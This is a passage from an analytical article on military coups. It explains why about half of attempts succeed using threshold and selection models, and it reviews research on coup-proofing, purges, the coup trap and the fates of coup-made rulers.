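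The payoff table shows why this defense is so effective. Suppose officer B commands a rival force and expects a successful junta to disband it, so his payoff when both officers back the coup falls from 1 to −1. He now does better by staying loyal whatever A does. Loyalty gives him 0 instead of −1 if A backs the coup, and 3 instead of 0 if A backs the government. No broadcast can win B over, because he would resist even if he were certain that A had joined the coup. If A understands this, he will back the government too.

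De Bruin's cases support the claim that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, but 16 attempts are too few to say by how much. She found only weak correlations between military strength and coup success, so the result probably doesn't just reflect differences in army size.

The evidence that counterbalancing prevents attempts is mixed. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that counterbalancing and higher defense spending can help prevent coups in the Middle East and North Africa, but that the best strategy depends on whether elite or combat officers are plotting. But Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the same region from 1950 to 2013, found that although coups became rarer, an incumbent's risk of falling to one stayed constant over his time in office, even in autocracies that had taken precautions. Plotters tended to strike just after a change of power or when a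 ruler had stayed so long that people expected him to go.

Creating a rival force can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, because officers who see it being built have a reason to act before it is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) describes the risk of military retaliation as significant and argues that rulers need to choose carefully when to create such a force.

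### Presidential guards

A presidential guard is a small rival force whose job is to protect the leader. Matthews found that plotters are less likely to capture the leader where such a guard exists. Coups in which the leader is captured succeed more often, so guards probably lower the success rate, either by preventing capture or simply by fighting the plotters.

This is also modest evidence that capture matters. The guard exists before the attempt begins, so it cannot be a result of how the attempt is going. But rulers who create guards may also take other precautions, which could explain some of the difference.

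A presidential guard can protect a ruler from other forces, but it can also overthrow him. In Niger, the guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023 and brought its commander, General Tchiani, to power. Three years later, the guard reportedly drove rebelling soldiers away from Tchiani's palace. So a guard may make coup attempts by people outside it less likely to succeed, while giving its own commander an excellent chance of seizing power. Matthews's results don't show whether guards reduce the number of attempts.

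### Coups during civil wars

A civil war gives soldiers new reasons to overthrow the government. Powell (2017) describes how Malian soldiers complained in 2012 that President Amadou Toumani Touré was giving them too few resources to fight rebels. That March, a mutiny turned into a coup that removed him. In the crisis that followed, Islamists gained control of nearly half the country. In Burkina Faso, which had two coups in 2022, the officers behind each coup blamed the government they overthrew for its failures against jihadists.

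War could raise the success rate, because fewer troops may be available to defend the capital while much of the army is away fighting, and because officers may be especially unwilling to fight each other while a common enemy is advancing. It could also lower the rate, because soldiers who are angry enough may launch an attempt with poor odds.

The recent African attempts are too few to show whether coups succeed more often in countries with serious insurgencies. Since 2020, 5 of 7 attempts have succeeded (71%) in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which all face such insurgencies, compared with 6 of 11 (55%) elsewhere in Africa. If one of those five successes had failed, the gap would almost disappear. The 11 attempts elsewhere also include some in countries with armed conflicts, such as Chad and Sudan.

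Colpus's figure of less than 40% for the most violent attempts covers coups whose death toll reaches that of a civil war. It doesn't measure how often coups succeed in countries already at war, where a coup can be over in a day with no deaths.

### Foreign intervention

Outside governments can punish a successful coup or help defeat one in progress. Sanctions reduce the value of winning, so they should mainly deter attempts. Singh cites a change in coup makers' language as evidence that outside disapproval matters. They used to say openly that soldiers would govern better than civilians, but now they deny that a coup has happened and promise a quick return to democracy.

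In Baker and colleagues' model, a smaller prize also makes success less likely, because each potential recruit gains less from joining. If sanctions halve *b* from 2 to 1 while *k* stays at 1, the strongest regime that plotters can topple falls from θ = 2/3 to θ = 1/2. But other foreign powers can restore part of the prize. Singh notes that Burkina Faso's junta turned to Russia's Wagner Group after losing military cooperation with the European Union.

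Military help from abroad has a more direct effect on whether coups succeed, as in Benin in 2025 and Niger in 2026, where foreign forces could work with troops still loyal to the government. If the whole army had joined the plotters within the first hour, foreign forces would have had to invade to reverse the coup, which other governments are much less willing to do.

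## Why is the success rate close to one half?

Plotters launch an attempt only when they like their chances, so coup attempts are not a random sample of opportunities. Researchers call this selection. Rival forces, loyal guards and foreign troops all make a coup harder, but if plotters leave well-defended governments alone, the datasets will contain mostly attempts that had a reasonable chance. Success rates may therefore differ less between well-defended and weak governments than one might expect.

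### The launch threshold

A plotter deciding whether to launch a coup faces the same calculation as a soldier deciding whether to join one. If he would gain *B* from success and lose *C* from failure, compared with doing nothing, he should act when his chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the plotter is willing to act. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) use almost the same formula in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*. They take it from Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which a would-be criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment.

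| Stakes | Launch threshold |
|---|---|
| Gain is three times the loss | 25% |
| Gain is twice the loss | 33% |
| Gain equals loss | 50% |
| Loss is twice the gain | 67% |
| Loss is three times the gain | 75% |

The threshold is exactly one half only if *B* equals *C*, but it stays fairly close to that even when *B* and *C* are quite unequal. If some plotters have twice as much to gain as to lose, and an equal number have twice as much to lose as to gain, their average threshold is still 50%.

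### How selection changes the record

If 100 opportunities for a coup have chances of success spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and plotters act only when the chance is above a threshold of 50%, they will attempt about 50 coups. The chances of success for these attempts average 75%, so about 75% of them succeed, compared with an average chance of 50% across all 100 opportunities.

Now suppose governments improve their defenses so that the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. The share above the threshold is then 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, and those attempts succeed 65% of the time. The next table continues the example.

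| Highest chance of success | Average chance across all opportunities | Opportunities taken | Success rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 37.5% | 65% |
| 0.60 | 30% | 16.7% | 55% |
| 0.55 | 27.5% | 9.1% | 52.5% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of attempts falls by 82% but the success rate falls by only 30%. The rate cannot drop below 50%, however strong governments become, because plotters would stop trying before their chances fell that low. Stronger governments therefore reduce the number of attempts more than the success rate.

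This roughly fits the historical record, in which attempts became much rarer while the success rate barely changed. But the example's success rate starts at 75%, while the real one has been near 50% all along. If the chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 50% success rate would mean that plotters took every opportunity, however hopeless.

The example comes closer to the observed success rate of about one half if good opportunities are rare. Suppose 65 of the 100 opportunities have a 30% chance of success, 30 have a 50% chance and only 5 have an 80% chance. Plotters who act when the chance is 50% or better launch 35 attempts and succeed in 19, or 54%.

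Some of the coups most likely to succeed may also be missing from the record. A president who learns that nearly the whole army has turned against him may resign before anyone acts, and a researcher may then record a resignation instead of a successful coup.

### Moving as soon as the odds are good enough

Timing is another reason attempts cluster near the threshold. A plot usually starts with a few officers and poor odds. Each recruit improves the odds but might also inform the authorities. If the chance of success climbs slowly from 30% and the plotters move the moment it reaches 50%, about half of such attempts will succeed. Against a stronger government, plotters need longer to reach 50%, and more of them give up or get caught, but those who move still win about half the time.

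Plotters might do better by waiting, though. Suppose another week of recruiting would raise their chance of success from *p* to *p* + *d*, with a risk *r* that the authorities discover them. If discovery is as costly as a failed attempt, waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*)(*p* + *d*) > *p*.

Suppose plotters have a 50% chance of success and could raise it to 55% by waiting a week. If the risk of discovery during that week is 5%, waiting is worthwhile, because their overall chance becomes 0.95 × 0.55, or 52.3%. If the risk is 10%, waiting lowers their chance to 0.90 × 0.55, or 49.5%. Plotters therefore have reason to move at the threshold only if the risk of discovery is high enough to cancel the gain from waiting. Under a government with incompetent informers, patient plotters would wait for better odds, and more of them would succeed.

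A sudden crisis could also push plotters well past their threshold. The London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes a student study of 150 countries over four decades, which found that rapid political and economic changes predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone.

If plotters judge their chances correctly, each attempt's chance of success is at least the plotters' threshold, so their success rate cannot be lower than their average threshold. A success rate of 50% would then mean that the average threshold is 50% or lower.

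This rule fails when plotters are overconfident. Plotters who think they have a 50% chance but really have a 40% chance will succeed 40% of the time. A 50% success rate could therefore come from plotters who require a 50% chance and estimate their chances accurately, or from plotters who require a 60% chance and overestimate their chances by ten points.

Plotters' success rate can fall below their threshold even if they are not overconfident on average. Suppose 80 opportunities have a 40% chance of success and 20 have a 60% chance. In each group, half the plotters overestimate their chance by 15 points and half underestimate it by 15. If plotters act only when they estimate at least a 50% chance, only those who overestimated will act. They make 50 attempts and succeed in 22, or 44%, although their average estimate was 59%. Plotters who understood this could correct for it by requiring a higher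 estimated chance before acting.

### Does the success rate measure only the stakes?

Capozza argues that the success rate reflects the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, not the strength of the governments they attack. On this view, plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, and a success rate near one half means that *B* and *C* are roughly equal. Stronger governments face fewer attempts, but those attempts succeed about as often as attempts against weaker governments.

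In Capozza's model, a coup's strength comes from arms, command and proximity. The number of participants adds nothing by itself, so a mob differs from a coup in more than size. The model fits the argument that plotters choose when to act, because a few well-placed officers can judge their prospects and act quickly in a way that a crowd cannot.

Capozza says the theory also explains why the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. The threshold formula suggests how this might work. Albrecht and colleagues found success rates of 76.4% for elite officers and 29.0% for combat officers. If those rates equaled the two groups' thresholds, elite officers would have about 3.2 times as much to lose as to gain, and combat officers about 2.4 times as much to gain as to lose. This is plausible because a defense minister already has power and a comfortable life, so he risks a great deal to rise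 one step, while an obscure captain could become president.

But then the overall rate near one half would partly reflect the mix of plotters, about 40% elite officers and 60% combat officers, rather than equal stakes. If elite officers had led three quarters of all attempts, the overall success rate would have been about 65%. Singh explains the gap between the two groups differently, arguing that senior officers win more often because other soldiers find their claims of victory more credible.

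The theory also fits changes over time poorly. If foreign sanctions or the loss of Cold War patrons halved the value of taking power, a threshold of 50% would rise to 67%. Plotters would attempt fewer coups but succeed more often. In the Colpus data, however, the success rate was 39% from 1990 to 2001 and 52% from 2002 to 2019. Perhaps the penalty for failure fell along with the gains, or attempts became rarer mainly because governments became stronger. Plotters may also have misjudged their chances in the 1990s. Any of these explanations would reconcile the theory with these rates, but each needs its own evidence.

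That evidence is hard to get because nobody has measured *B* and *C*. In Ghana in 1979, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings risked execution after a failed attempt to take power. Mutinous soldiers freed him and overthrew the government, and the new rulers executed the former head of state, General Fred Akuffo. It's unclear how to put the value of ruling a country and the loss of one's life in the same units, and two plotters in the same coup might weigh them very differently.

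Our inability to measure *B* and *C* isn't evidence that they are equal. Inferring equal stakes from a 50% success rate and then using them to explain that rate would be circular, so a test needs a separate measure of the stakes. For example, if two countries differ mainly in how harshly they punish failed plotters, the harsher one should have fewer attempts and a higher success rate.

### Estimating desirability and feasibility separately

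Baker and colleagues fit their model of joining a coup to real data, treating each country in each year as a separate game. An attempt takes place if the benefit of a successful coup, *b*, is above zero, and it succeeds if enough people join.

The benefit and the government's strength, θ, can't be observed directly, so Baker and colleagues assume that each depends partly on recorded features of the country, such as income, and partly on chance. They then choose the weights on those features that best fit the observed attempts and outcomes. Because they set the cost of failure at 1, *b* is the ratio of the benefit to that cost.

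In Baker and colleagues' model, a larger prize makes success more likely because soldiers will join at worse odds. Capozza's theory predicts the opposite, because plotters will launch a coup at worse odds when the prize is larger. The predictions differ because Baker and colleagues' model has no launch threshold, so it leaves out the kind of selection that Capozza considers decisive.

It offers a different reason why the success rate can stay stable while attempts become rarer. In the version without country features, if the average benefit falls enough to cut attempts by three quarters, the success rate falls only from about 45% to 43%. Benefits follow a bell curve, and attempts come from its upper tail, where the benefit is above zero. As the whole curve shifts down, fewer cases remain above zero, but those that do are above it by nearly as much as before.

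### What Baker and colleagues found

Their data come from the Cline Center and cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years. There was coup activity in 839 of these, and it succeeded in 376, or 44.8%. This is well below the Cline Center's own success rate, and the way Baker and colleagues classify attempts by strength suggests why:

| Strength of attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
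|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (conspiratorial) | 198 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Neither weak nor strong | 559 | 305 | 54.6% |
| Strong (popular) | 82 | 71 | 86.6% |

If all 198 cases were genuine attempts, it is very unlikely that every one would have failed. The Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that never led to an open move, so many of these cases are probably plots. Without these 198 cases, 376 of 641 attempts succeeded, or 58.7%, which is close to the 55.7% in version 2.1.3 of the Cline Center's data. If Baker and colleagues counted plots as failed coups, their estimates overstate how often governments defeat open attempts.

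Lower income, slower growth, weaker democracy, newer political institutions and protests all go with higher estimated benefits, and therefore with more attempts. The estimates of government strength are much less precise, because only years with an attempt provide information about whether the government could survive one.

To show what the estimates imply, Baker and colleagues simulated alternative histories for the 5,076 country-years with complete data. In each history, they raised one feature by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between country-years.

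| Scenario | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 398 | 173 | 43.5% |
| More democracy | 370 | 163 | 43.9% |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 200 | 50.2% |
| More reliable information | 398 | 173 | 43.6% |

More democracy lowers the number of attempts by 7% and barely changes the success rate, which resembles the historical pattern. More reliable information hardly changes the number of attempts or the success rate, but it makes large failed coups rarer because fewer people join an attempt that is going to lose.

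Coup-proofing measures, which are meant to stop coups, appear to help them succeed. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because governments adopt such measures when they fear a coup, so the measures are most common where governments are already weak. The simulation therefore doesn't show what would happen if a particular ruler created a presidential guard.

The model assumes from the start that coup-proofing leaves the number of attempts unchanged, so this is not a finding. Baker and colleagues checked a version in which coup-proofing could also affect benefits, and found no clear effect. But plotters in that version still did not consider how likely they were to win.

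They also had to drop more than half of the country-years from their main analysis because of missing data. They describe the simulations as illustrations rather than firm conclusions about what causes coups. Each simulation holds everything else fixed, but greater democracy, for example, might also change economic growth, which would change the number of attempts again.

### Do plotters avoid harder targets?

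*Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012), a doctoral dissertation, allows a more direct test of selection because it lets the same features affect both whether plotters attempt a coup and whether they succeed. It uses a two-stage model with data on 151 countries. The first stage estimates the chance of an attempt in each country and year. The second estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds, correcting for the fact that attempts are not random.

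Without the correction, comparing outcomes can mislead. Suppose only strong plotters dare to attack presidents with good guards. They might succeed as often as weak plotters who attack unguarded presidents, which would make guards look useless. The two-stage model is meant to account for features that affect both the decision to attack and the outcome, such as the plotters' strength. These features aren't in the data, so the correction depends on assumptions about them.

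Powell distinguishes between giving soldiers more resources, which should make them less willing to attempt a coup, and dividing the security forces, which should make a coup harder to organize. The figures below mostly compare countries at the 20th and 80th percentiles of each measure.

| Increase in | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls |
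| Armored vehicles per soldier | Falls by 31% | No clear change |
| Paramilitary share of all forces | No clear change | Falls by 31% |
| Counterbalancing index | No clear change | Falls from 69% to 36% |
| Number of separate ground forces | No clear change | Falls from 77% to 22% |

Dividing the security forces lowered the success rate of coups but had no clear effect on the number of attempts. Powell had expected it mainly to reduce attempts, as it should if plotters recognized harder targets and avoided them. The lower success rate is evidence against the claim that success is unrelated to the strength of governments. Perhaps plotters underestimate how hard rival forces will fight.

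However, the evidence for the three effects in the lower rows of the last column is weak. Each is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimates are based on 83 to 231 years with an attempt, so the large drops in the table are very uncertain.

The result for military spending also fits poorly with a simple threshold model. Well-paid soldiers have less to gain from a coup, so they should wait for better odds and succeed more often when they act. Powell found that they succeed less often, and attributes this to good pay giving the rest of the army a reason to resist whoever rebels. If so, higher spending lowers *p* as well as *B*.

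Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for more than 30 years, used both methods. Military spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975. He also created so many rival units that by 1980 Zaire ranked in the 90th percentile for both counterbalancing and the number of separate forces. The analyst Steven Metz wrote in 1996 that these forces had not prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. This matches Powell's statistical result, but Powell notes that Metz was counting plots that nobody carried out. Without those plots, Zaire looks more like a case of successful deterrence.

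Powell's findings on deterrence also conflict. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, an article from the same year as the dissertation, covers 1961 to 2000 and reports that both kinds of coup-proofing deter coups. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) cites that article for the claim that counterbalancing undermines the ability to attempt a coup. The dissertation uses data up to 2008 and several measures of counterbalancing, which may explain the difference, but a deterrent effect that depends on such choices is not well established.

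Both the article and the dissertation conclude that features of the military matter more than the economy. In the dissertation, a country's income has no clear effect on attempts once Powell accounts for spending per soldier. Without that adjustment, a fall from the 80th to the 20th percentile of income raises the yearly chance of an attempt from 2.2% to 3.5%. Powell infers that wealth prevents coups mainly by letting governments pay their soldiers well.

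### Testing 66 proposed causes

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and a study's results can depend on which of them it includes. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 in more than three million regressions, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Like Miller and colleagues, they used extreme bounds analysis, combining a core set of seven common variables with every possible combination of up to three others.

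They counted a cause as robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimates was on one side of zero. Most causes did not meet this threshold. Slow economic growth, earlier coups, government crises, purges, strikes and repression were robustly associated with more coup attempts. Secure property rights and democratic neighbors were associated with fewer. Income, democracy and the characteristics of the military, including coup-proofing, were not robust.

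Gassebner and colleagues stress that a cause can fail such a strict test and still matter. Powell's finding on spending per soldier could therefore still be right, but their result for the military shows that it may depend on what else is in the model. Their result for rival forces agrees with Powell's dissertation, which also found no clear effect on attempts.

The threshold formula helps interpret some of these results. Where governments do not have to respect property rights, controlling the state gives access to more wealth, so *B* is higher. Economic decline and political unrest may raise *p* by convincing plotters that others will accept a new government. A higher *B* should lower the success rate, because people with worse odds would be tempted to try. Gassebner and colleagues studied only whether attempts took place, so their study cannot show whether this happens.

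Gassebner and colleagues found that repressive governments face more coup attempts. This result fits the formula worst, because repressive governments punish failed plotters more harshly, which should raise *C* and discourage attempts. The researchers point to a theory in which rulers repress people instead of making concessions and accept some risk of overthrow. The formula also assumes that an officer who stays loyal is safe, which may not be true under a repressive government.

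### Plotters who fear a purge

An officer who expects the president to arrest him next week cannot keep what he has by doing nothing. Let *D* be the expected loss from staying loyal. He should act if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than −*D*, which gives a threshold of

*p* > (*C* − *D*)/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* equals *C* and *D* is half as large, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. If a purge would be as bad as a failed coup, the threshold is zero, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

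This could explain Capozza's conclusion that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. Selective terror punishes those who rebel, which raises *C*. Indiscriminate terror also endangers loyal officers, which raises *D* and gives them a reason to rebel.

Several coups fit this pattern. Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Powell notes that the 2008 coup in Mauritania followed the dismissal of the heads of every branch of the armed forces. A similar attempt failed in Kenya in 1982. President Daniel arap Moi was filling the military with members of his own ethnic group, and the air force, which still consisted mainly of other groups, launched a bloody coup attempt.

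The statistical evidence on purges is mixed. Gassebner and colleagues found that purges are robustly associated with coup attempts, but Powell found no clear effect of cutting the number of soldiers or of removing ethnic groups from power. A purge might provoke some officers while removing others who would have rebelled later, and the two effects could cancel out. Rulers also purge officers they already suspect, so coups that follow purges may come from plots that already existed.

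Frightened plotters should accept worse odds, making attempts more common and less successful. In the example with chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, lowering the minimum chance at which plotters act from 50% to 25% raises the share of opportunities taken from 50% to 75% and lowers the success rate from 75% to 62.5%. An overall rate near one half could therefore be an average of desperate attempts and much more careful ones. If one attempt in five came from officers who feared a purge and succeeded only 20% of the time, the others would have to succeed 57.5% of the time for the overall rate to be 50%.

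## What happens after a coup fails or succeeds?

A coup that counts as a failure can still remove the leader it targets. In February 1976, Nigerian officers killed the head of the ruling junta, General Murtala Muhammad, but the rest of the junta kept control and chose Olusegun Obasanjo to replace him. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) calls the coup botched because it killed the leader but left his regime in place. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed more completely. They wanted to hold the Soviet Union together, but it dissolved four months after their coup collapsed.

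Usually the ruler survives, and a dictator who does so often ends up with more power than he had before.

### How rulers respond to a failed coup

On 23 March 1971, soldiers attacked the residence of Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone's leader. The army's commander, Brigadier John Bangura, took charge of the attempt and announced it on the radio. But part of the army refused to follow him, the third-in-command denounced the coup in his own broadcast, and other senior officers arrested Bangura.

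Within three days Stevens signed a defense pact with Guinea, which sent 200 to 300 soldiers to protect him. He paid the soldiers who had stayed loyal to accept the foreign troops and give up their own weapons. In April he proposed a new paramilitary force and had parliament pass a constitution that made him executive president. The government executed Bangura in June. Stevens stayed in power until 1985, when he retired in favor of a successor he had picked.

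Political scientists call this process personalization, because the ruler takes control of appointments and decisions away from his allies. Researchers examined whether it typically follows failed coups, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They used a personalism score from 0 to 1, based on eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, such as whether the ruler promotes officers for loyalty, and four concern the ruling party. Stevens's score rose from 0.25 before the coup attempt to 0.59 after it.

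On average, scores rose by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the ruler survived one. The timing also suggests that failed coups contributed to the increase. The predicted score fell slightly in the years before a failed coup, then rose from 0.37 to 0.50 in the two years after it.

The researchers also compared 23 rulers who survived a coup with a weighted mix of other rulers whose scores had followed a similar path. After a year, the survivors' scores were about 0.06 higher. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no comparable effect, so the increase doesn't seem to be a general response to danger. A failed coup exposes the ruler's enemies within the regime, and for a while nobody can credibly threaten him with another.

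These 23 cases probably overstate the effect, because they exclude rulers who fell to another coup within three years, some of whom may have provoked their own overthrow by trying to concentrate power. The effect is also weaker over the long run, and at best borderline statistically significant. Most of the increase is in control of the security forces rather than the party.

Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* examines data on military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003. It finds that successful coups give new dictators the same kind of opportunity, because the remaining elites temporarily find it harder to organize against them.

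Civilians lose their posts too. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) tracks the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11% of the cabinet, or two to three more ministers in a cabinet of 25. Defense ministers, foreign ministers and deputy leaders were most at risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the dictator's party. Loyal veterans with minor portfolios were no more likely to be replaced than in other years.

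In *Replication of The Morning After* (2023), Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues reproduced the original results and then tried other statistical models. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of attempts to repeat published research, lists one reproduction of Bokobza and colleagues' study, with a mixed outcome. The basic finding therefore seems sound, but its details may depend on the statistical model.

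Purges after a failed coup may help dictators stay in office. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, found that authoritarian rulers lasted longer the more severe the purge, while democratic leaders gained no such advantage. But only a dictator in a strong position can purge his army harshly, and such a dictator would probably have lasted longer anyway.

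Rulers also build up rival armed forces after a failed coup, a practice called counterbalancing. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Artem Kyzym compared how counterbalancing changed in dictatorships that had a failed coup and in those that did not. He found a statistically significant but moderate increase after failed coups. Counterbalancing is less likely to provoke another coup at that point, because the officers most likely to attempt one have just lost.

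Researchers disagree about whether governments repress ordinary citizens more after failed coups. Some have found an increase, while others compared the year before with the year after and found no clear change. For 30 failed coups in dictatorships between 1990 and 2014, the median change in killings of civilians by government forces was zero, although a few governments killed many more people than before.

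Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argue that failed coups can also lead to democracy, because a ruler who learns that his army is unreliable may prefer to reform and negotiate a safe exit. This seems uncommon. About 6% of failed coups against dictatorships led to democracy, and another 3% led to a new dictatorship. A later review of African cases found that some apparent democratizations came from quirks in the data, and concluded that failed coups mostly reinforce the course the ruler had already chosen.

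### The coup trap

A successful coup often leads to another. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that a coup makes further coups more likely. They call this the coup trap.

Poor countries have more coups, and coups might in turn keep countries poor, so Londregan and Poole estimated both effects together. They found that low income strongly raised the risk of a coup, but coups had little effect on income growth. A past coup still raised the risk of another after they accounted for income, so coups do not seem to lead to more coups mainly by making countries poorer.

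One possible explanation is that a general who seized power by force would struggle to convince his officers that doing so is wrong. Another is Singh's argument that officers who remember a successful coup expect the next attempt to succeed.

Coups might also have no effect on the risk of later coups. Suppose 20 fragile countries each have a 10% chance of a coup every year, and 80 stable countries each have a 1% chance, whatever happened the year before. Among countries that had a coup this year, the average risk next year is 7.4%, because most of them are fragile. Among the others it is 2.7%. A recent coup appears to nearly triple the risk, although in this example it has no effect.

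Londregan and Poole's adjustment for income accounts for only one such difference between countries. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) reviews research suggesting that economic development and competitive elections also affect the risk, and argues that countries stay at high risk until such conditions change. Whether preventing one coup would prevent later ones depends on whether coups themselves raise the risk or only reflect these conditions. This matters little for predicting where the next coup will happen, since a past coup is a warning sign either way.

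### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even if each attempt is likely to fail, a long enough series of attempts will probably include a success. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. For ten attempts at 10% each, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

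| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 3 attempts | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

A failed coup often makes the next one harder, so real attempts are not independent. Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya from 1969, survived attempts in 1975, 1980 and 1993. After the first, he cut the ruling council from twelve members to five and began to fill sensitive army posts with members of his tribe. After the second, which he defeated with the help of East German advisers, he armed "revolutionary committees" and created several overlapping paramilitary units. After the third, he relied on a single trusted guard force. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, he would have had only a 12.5% chance of surviving all three.

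Gaddafi is a famous case partly because he lasted so long, so his case doesn't show what usually happens. But we can calculate how much such defenses could matter. Suppose the first attempt has a 50% chance of success and each failure halves the next attempt's chance. Three attempts then give a 67% chance of at least one success, and an endless series gives only 71%. If the first attempt has a 10% chance, ten attempts give about 19%, compared with 65% if every attempt had a 10% chance.

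The simple formula can also overstate plotters' chances when nobody learns from earlier attempts. Suppose half of all governments are weak, so that any attempt has a 90% chance of success, and half are strong, so that any attempt has a 10% chance. The first attempt against a randomly chosen government succeeds half the time. If it fails, the government is 90% likely to be strong, so a second attempt has only an 18% chance. Three attempts give a 63.5% chance of at least one success, well below the 87.5% that the simple formula gives.

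Failure can also help the next plotters, who may learn which units will resist or which broadcasts they have to silence. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 50%, compared with 27% if it stays at 10% each time. A failed attempt can also create allies. Jerry Rawlings's failed attempt in Ghana in 1979 made him popular with the soldiers who later freed him.

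The number of attempts also depends on their chances of success. A plotter who insists on even odds would never launch the first of ten attempts that each have a 10% chance. A long series of unpromising attempts is therefore unlikely unless the plotters have very little to lose or badly misjudge their chances. Bolivia's 23 attempts don't contradict this, because they targeted many different governments and nearly half succeeded.

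Countries with a history of coups tend to have more coup attempts, but rulers who survive one tend to become harder to remove. Nobody has measured how the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next against the same ruler, so we don't know which effect is larger.

### A coup reversed in a week

Some coups succeed for a few days before they collapse. In September 2015, a transitional government in Burkina Faso was preparing elections after mass protests had driven out President Blaise Compaoré the year before. A commission recommended disbanding the presidential guard, which had protected Compaoré. Two days later, on 16 September, the guard burst into a cabinet meeting and detained the interim president, Michel Kafando, and the prime minister. General Gilbert Diendéré, a close ally of Compaoré, declared himself head of state the next day.

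Crowds protested, and regular army units marched on the capital while West African leaders negotiated. Kafando returned to office on 23 September, six days after Diendéré took over, so the coup fell one day short of the seven-day threshold for success. The restored government disbanded the guard within days and held elections in November.

In Burkina Faso in 2015, General Gilbert Diendéré controlled the presidential guard, the capital's best-armed unit, and had captured the president and prime minister, but most of the army never joined him. After his coup failed, the restored government disbanded the guard, which the guard had been trying to prevent.

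### How long do coup-made rulers last?

Rulers who survive the first week still face a high risk of being removed irregularly. Between 1945 and 2015, 51% of leaders who came to power irregularly also left irregularly (158 of 308), compared with 14% of leaders who came to power by regular means (213 of 1,472). Irregular changes include rebellions and foreign invasions as well as coups.

Coups account for about two thirds of all irregular exits from power. If leaders who came to power irregularly had the same share of coups among their irregular exits, about one in three of these leaders fell to a coup.

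Leaders who took power in coups stayed for an average of 5.4 years. Incumbents who extended their rule by self-coups or similar means stayed an average of 10.8 years past the end of their legal terms. At any given time, the leaders who took power in coups were about 2.4 times as likely as the incumbents to be forced out, after adjusting for factors such as income and population. About half of them (70 of 141) were eventually forced out, compared with 28 of the 72 incumbents.

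The 141 leaders are far fewer than the successful coups since 1950. If many of the missing leaders headed short-lived juntas, the true average is below 5.4 years.

A new leader's risk of being forced out also depends on the kind of coup. Sudduth and Bell studied 773 leaders who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016, of whom 108 came to power in coups that replaced the whole regime and 95 in coups that only reshuffled its leadership. They estimate that leaders who replaced a regime by force, through a coup, a rebellion or mass protests, were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who emerged from a reshuffle or an emergency appointment.

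Sudduth and Bell argue that overthrowing an entire regime proves that the new ruler has strong and loyal supporters, much more than winning a quarrel inside a junta does. In their first years, leaders who had replaced a regime were safer from rebellions, mass protests and further regime-changing coups than even dictators who had taken office under their regime's normal rules.

The figures of 51% and 14% seem to contradict this because they include democracies, where leaders who take office by regular means can usually be voted out and so rarely need to be overthrown. The protection does not cover assassination or a palace coup by the ruler's own allies, and it fades as his original coalition changes.

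Sudduth and Bell's results therefore qualify the coup trap. A coup that only replaces one member of a junta with another exposes the regime's divisions and makes another attempt more likely. If the coup removes the old regime entirely, a few years without another attempt may follow.

Of the 11 coups that have succeeded in Africa since 2020, two were followed by another successful coup within about nine months, in Mali and Burkina Faso. A second coup does not always mean that the leaders of the first have lost power, however. In Mali, Colonel Assimi Goïta led both coups. He let a retired officer serve as interim president after the first, then removed him in the second.

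### How often does elected rule return?

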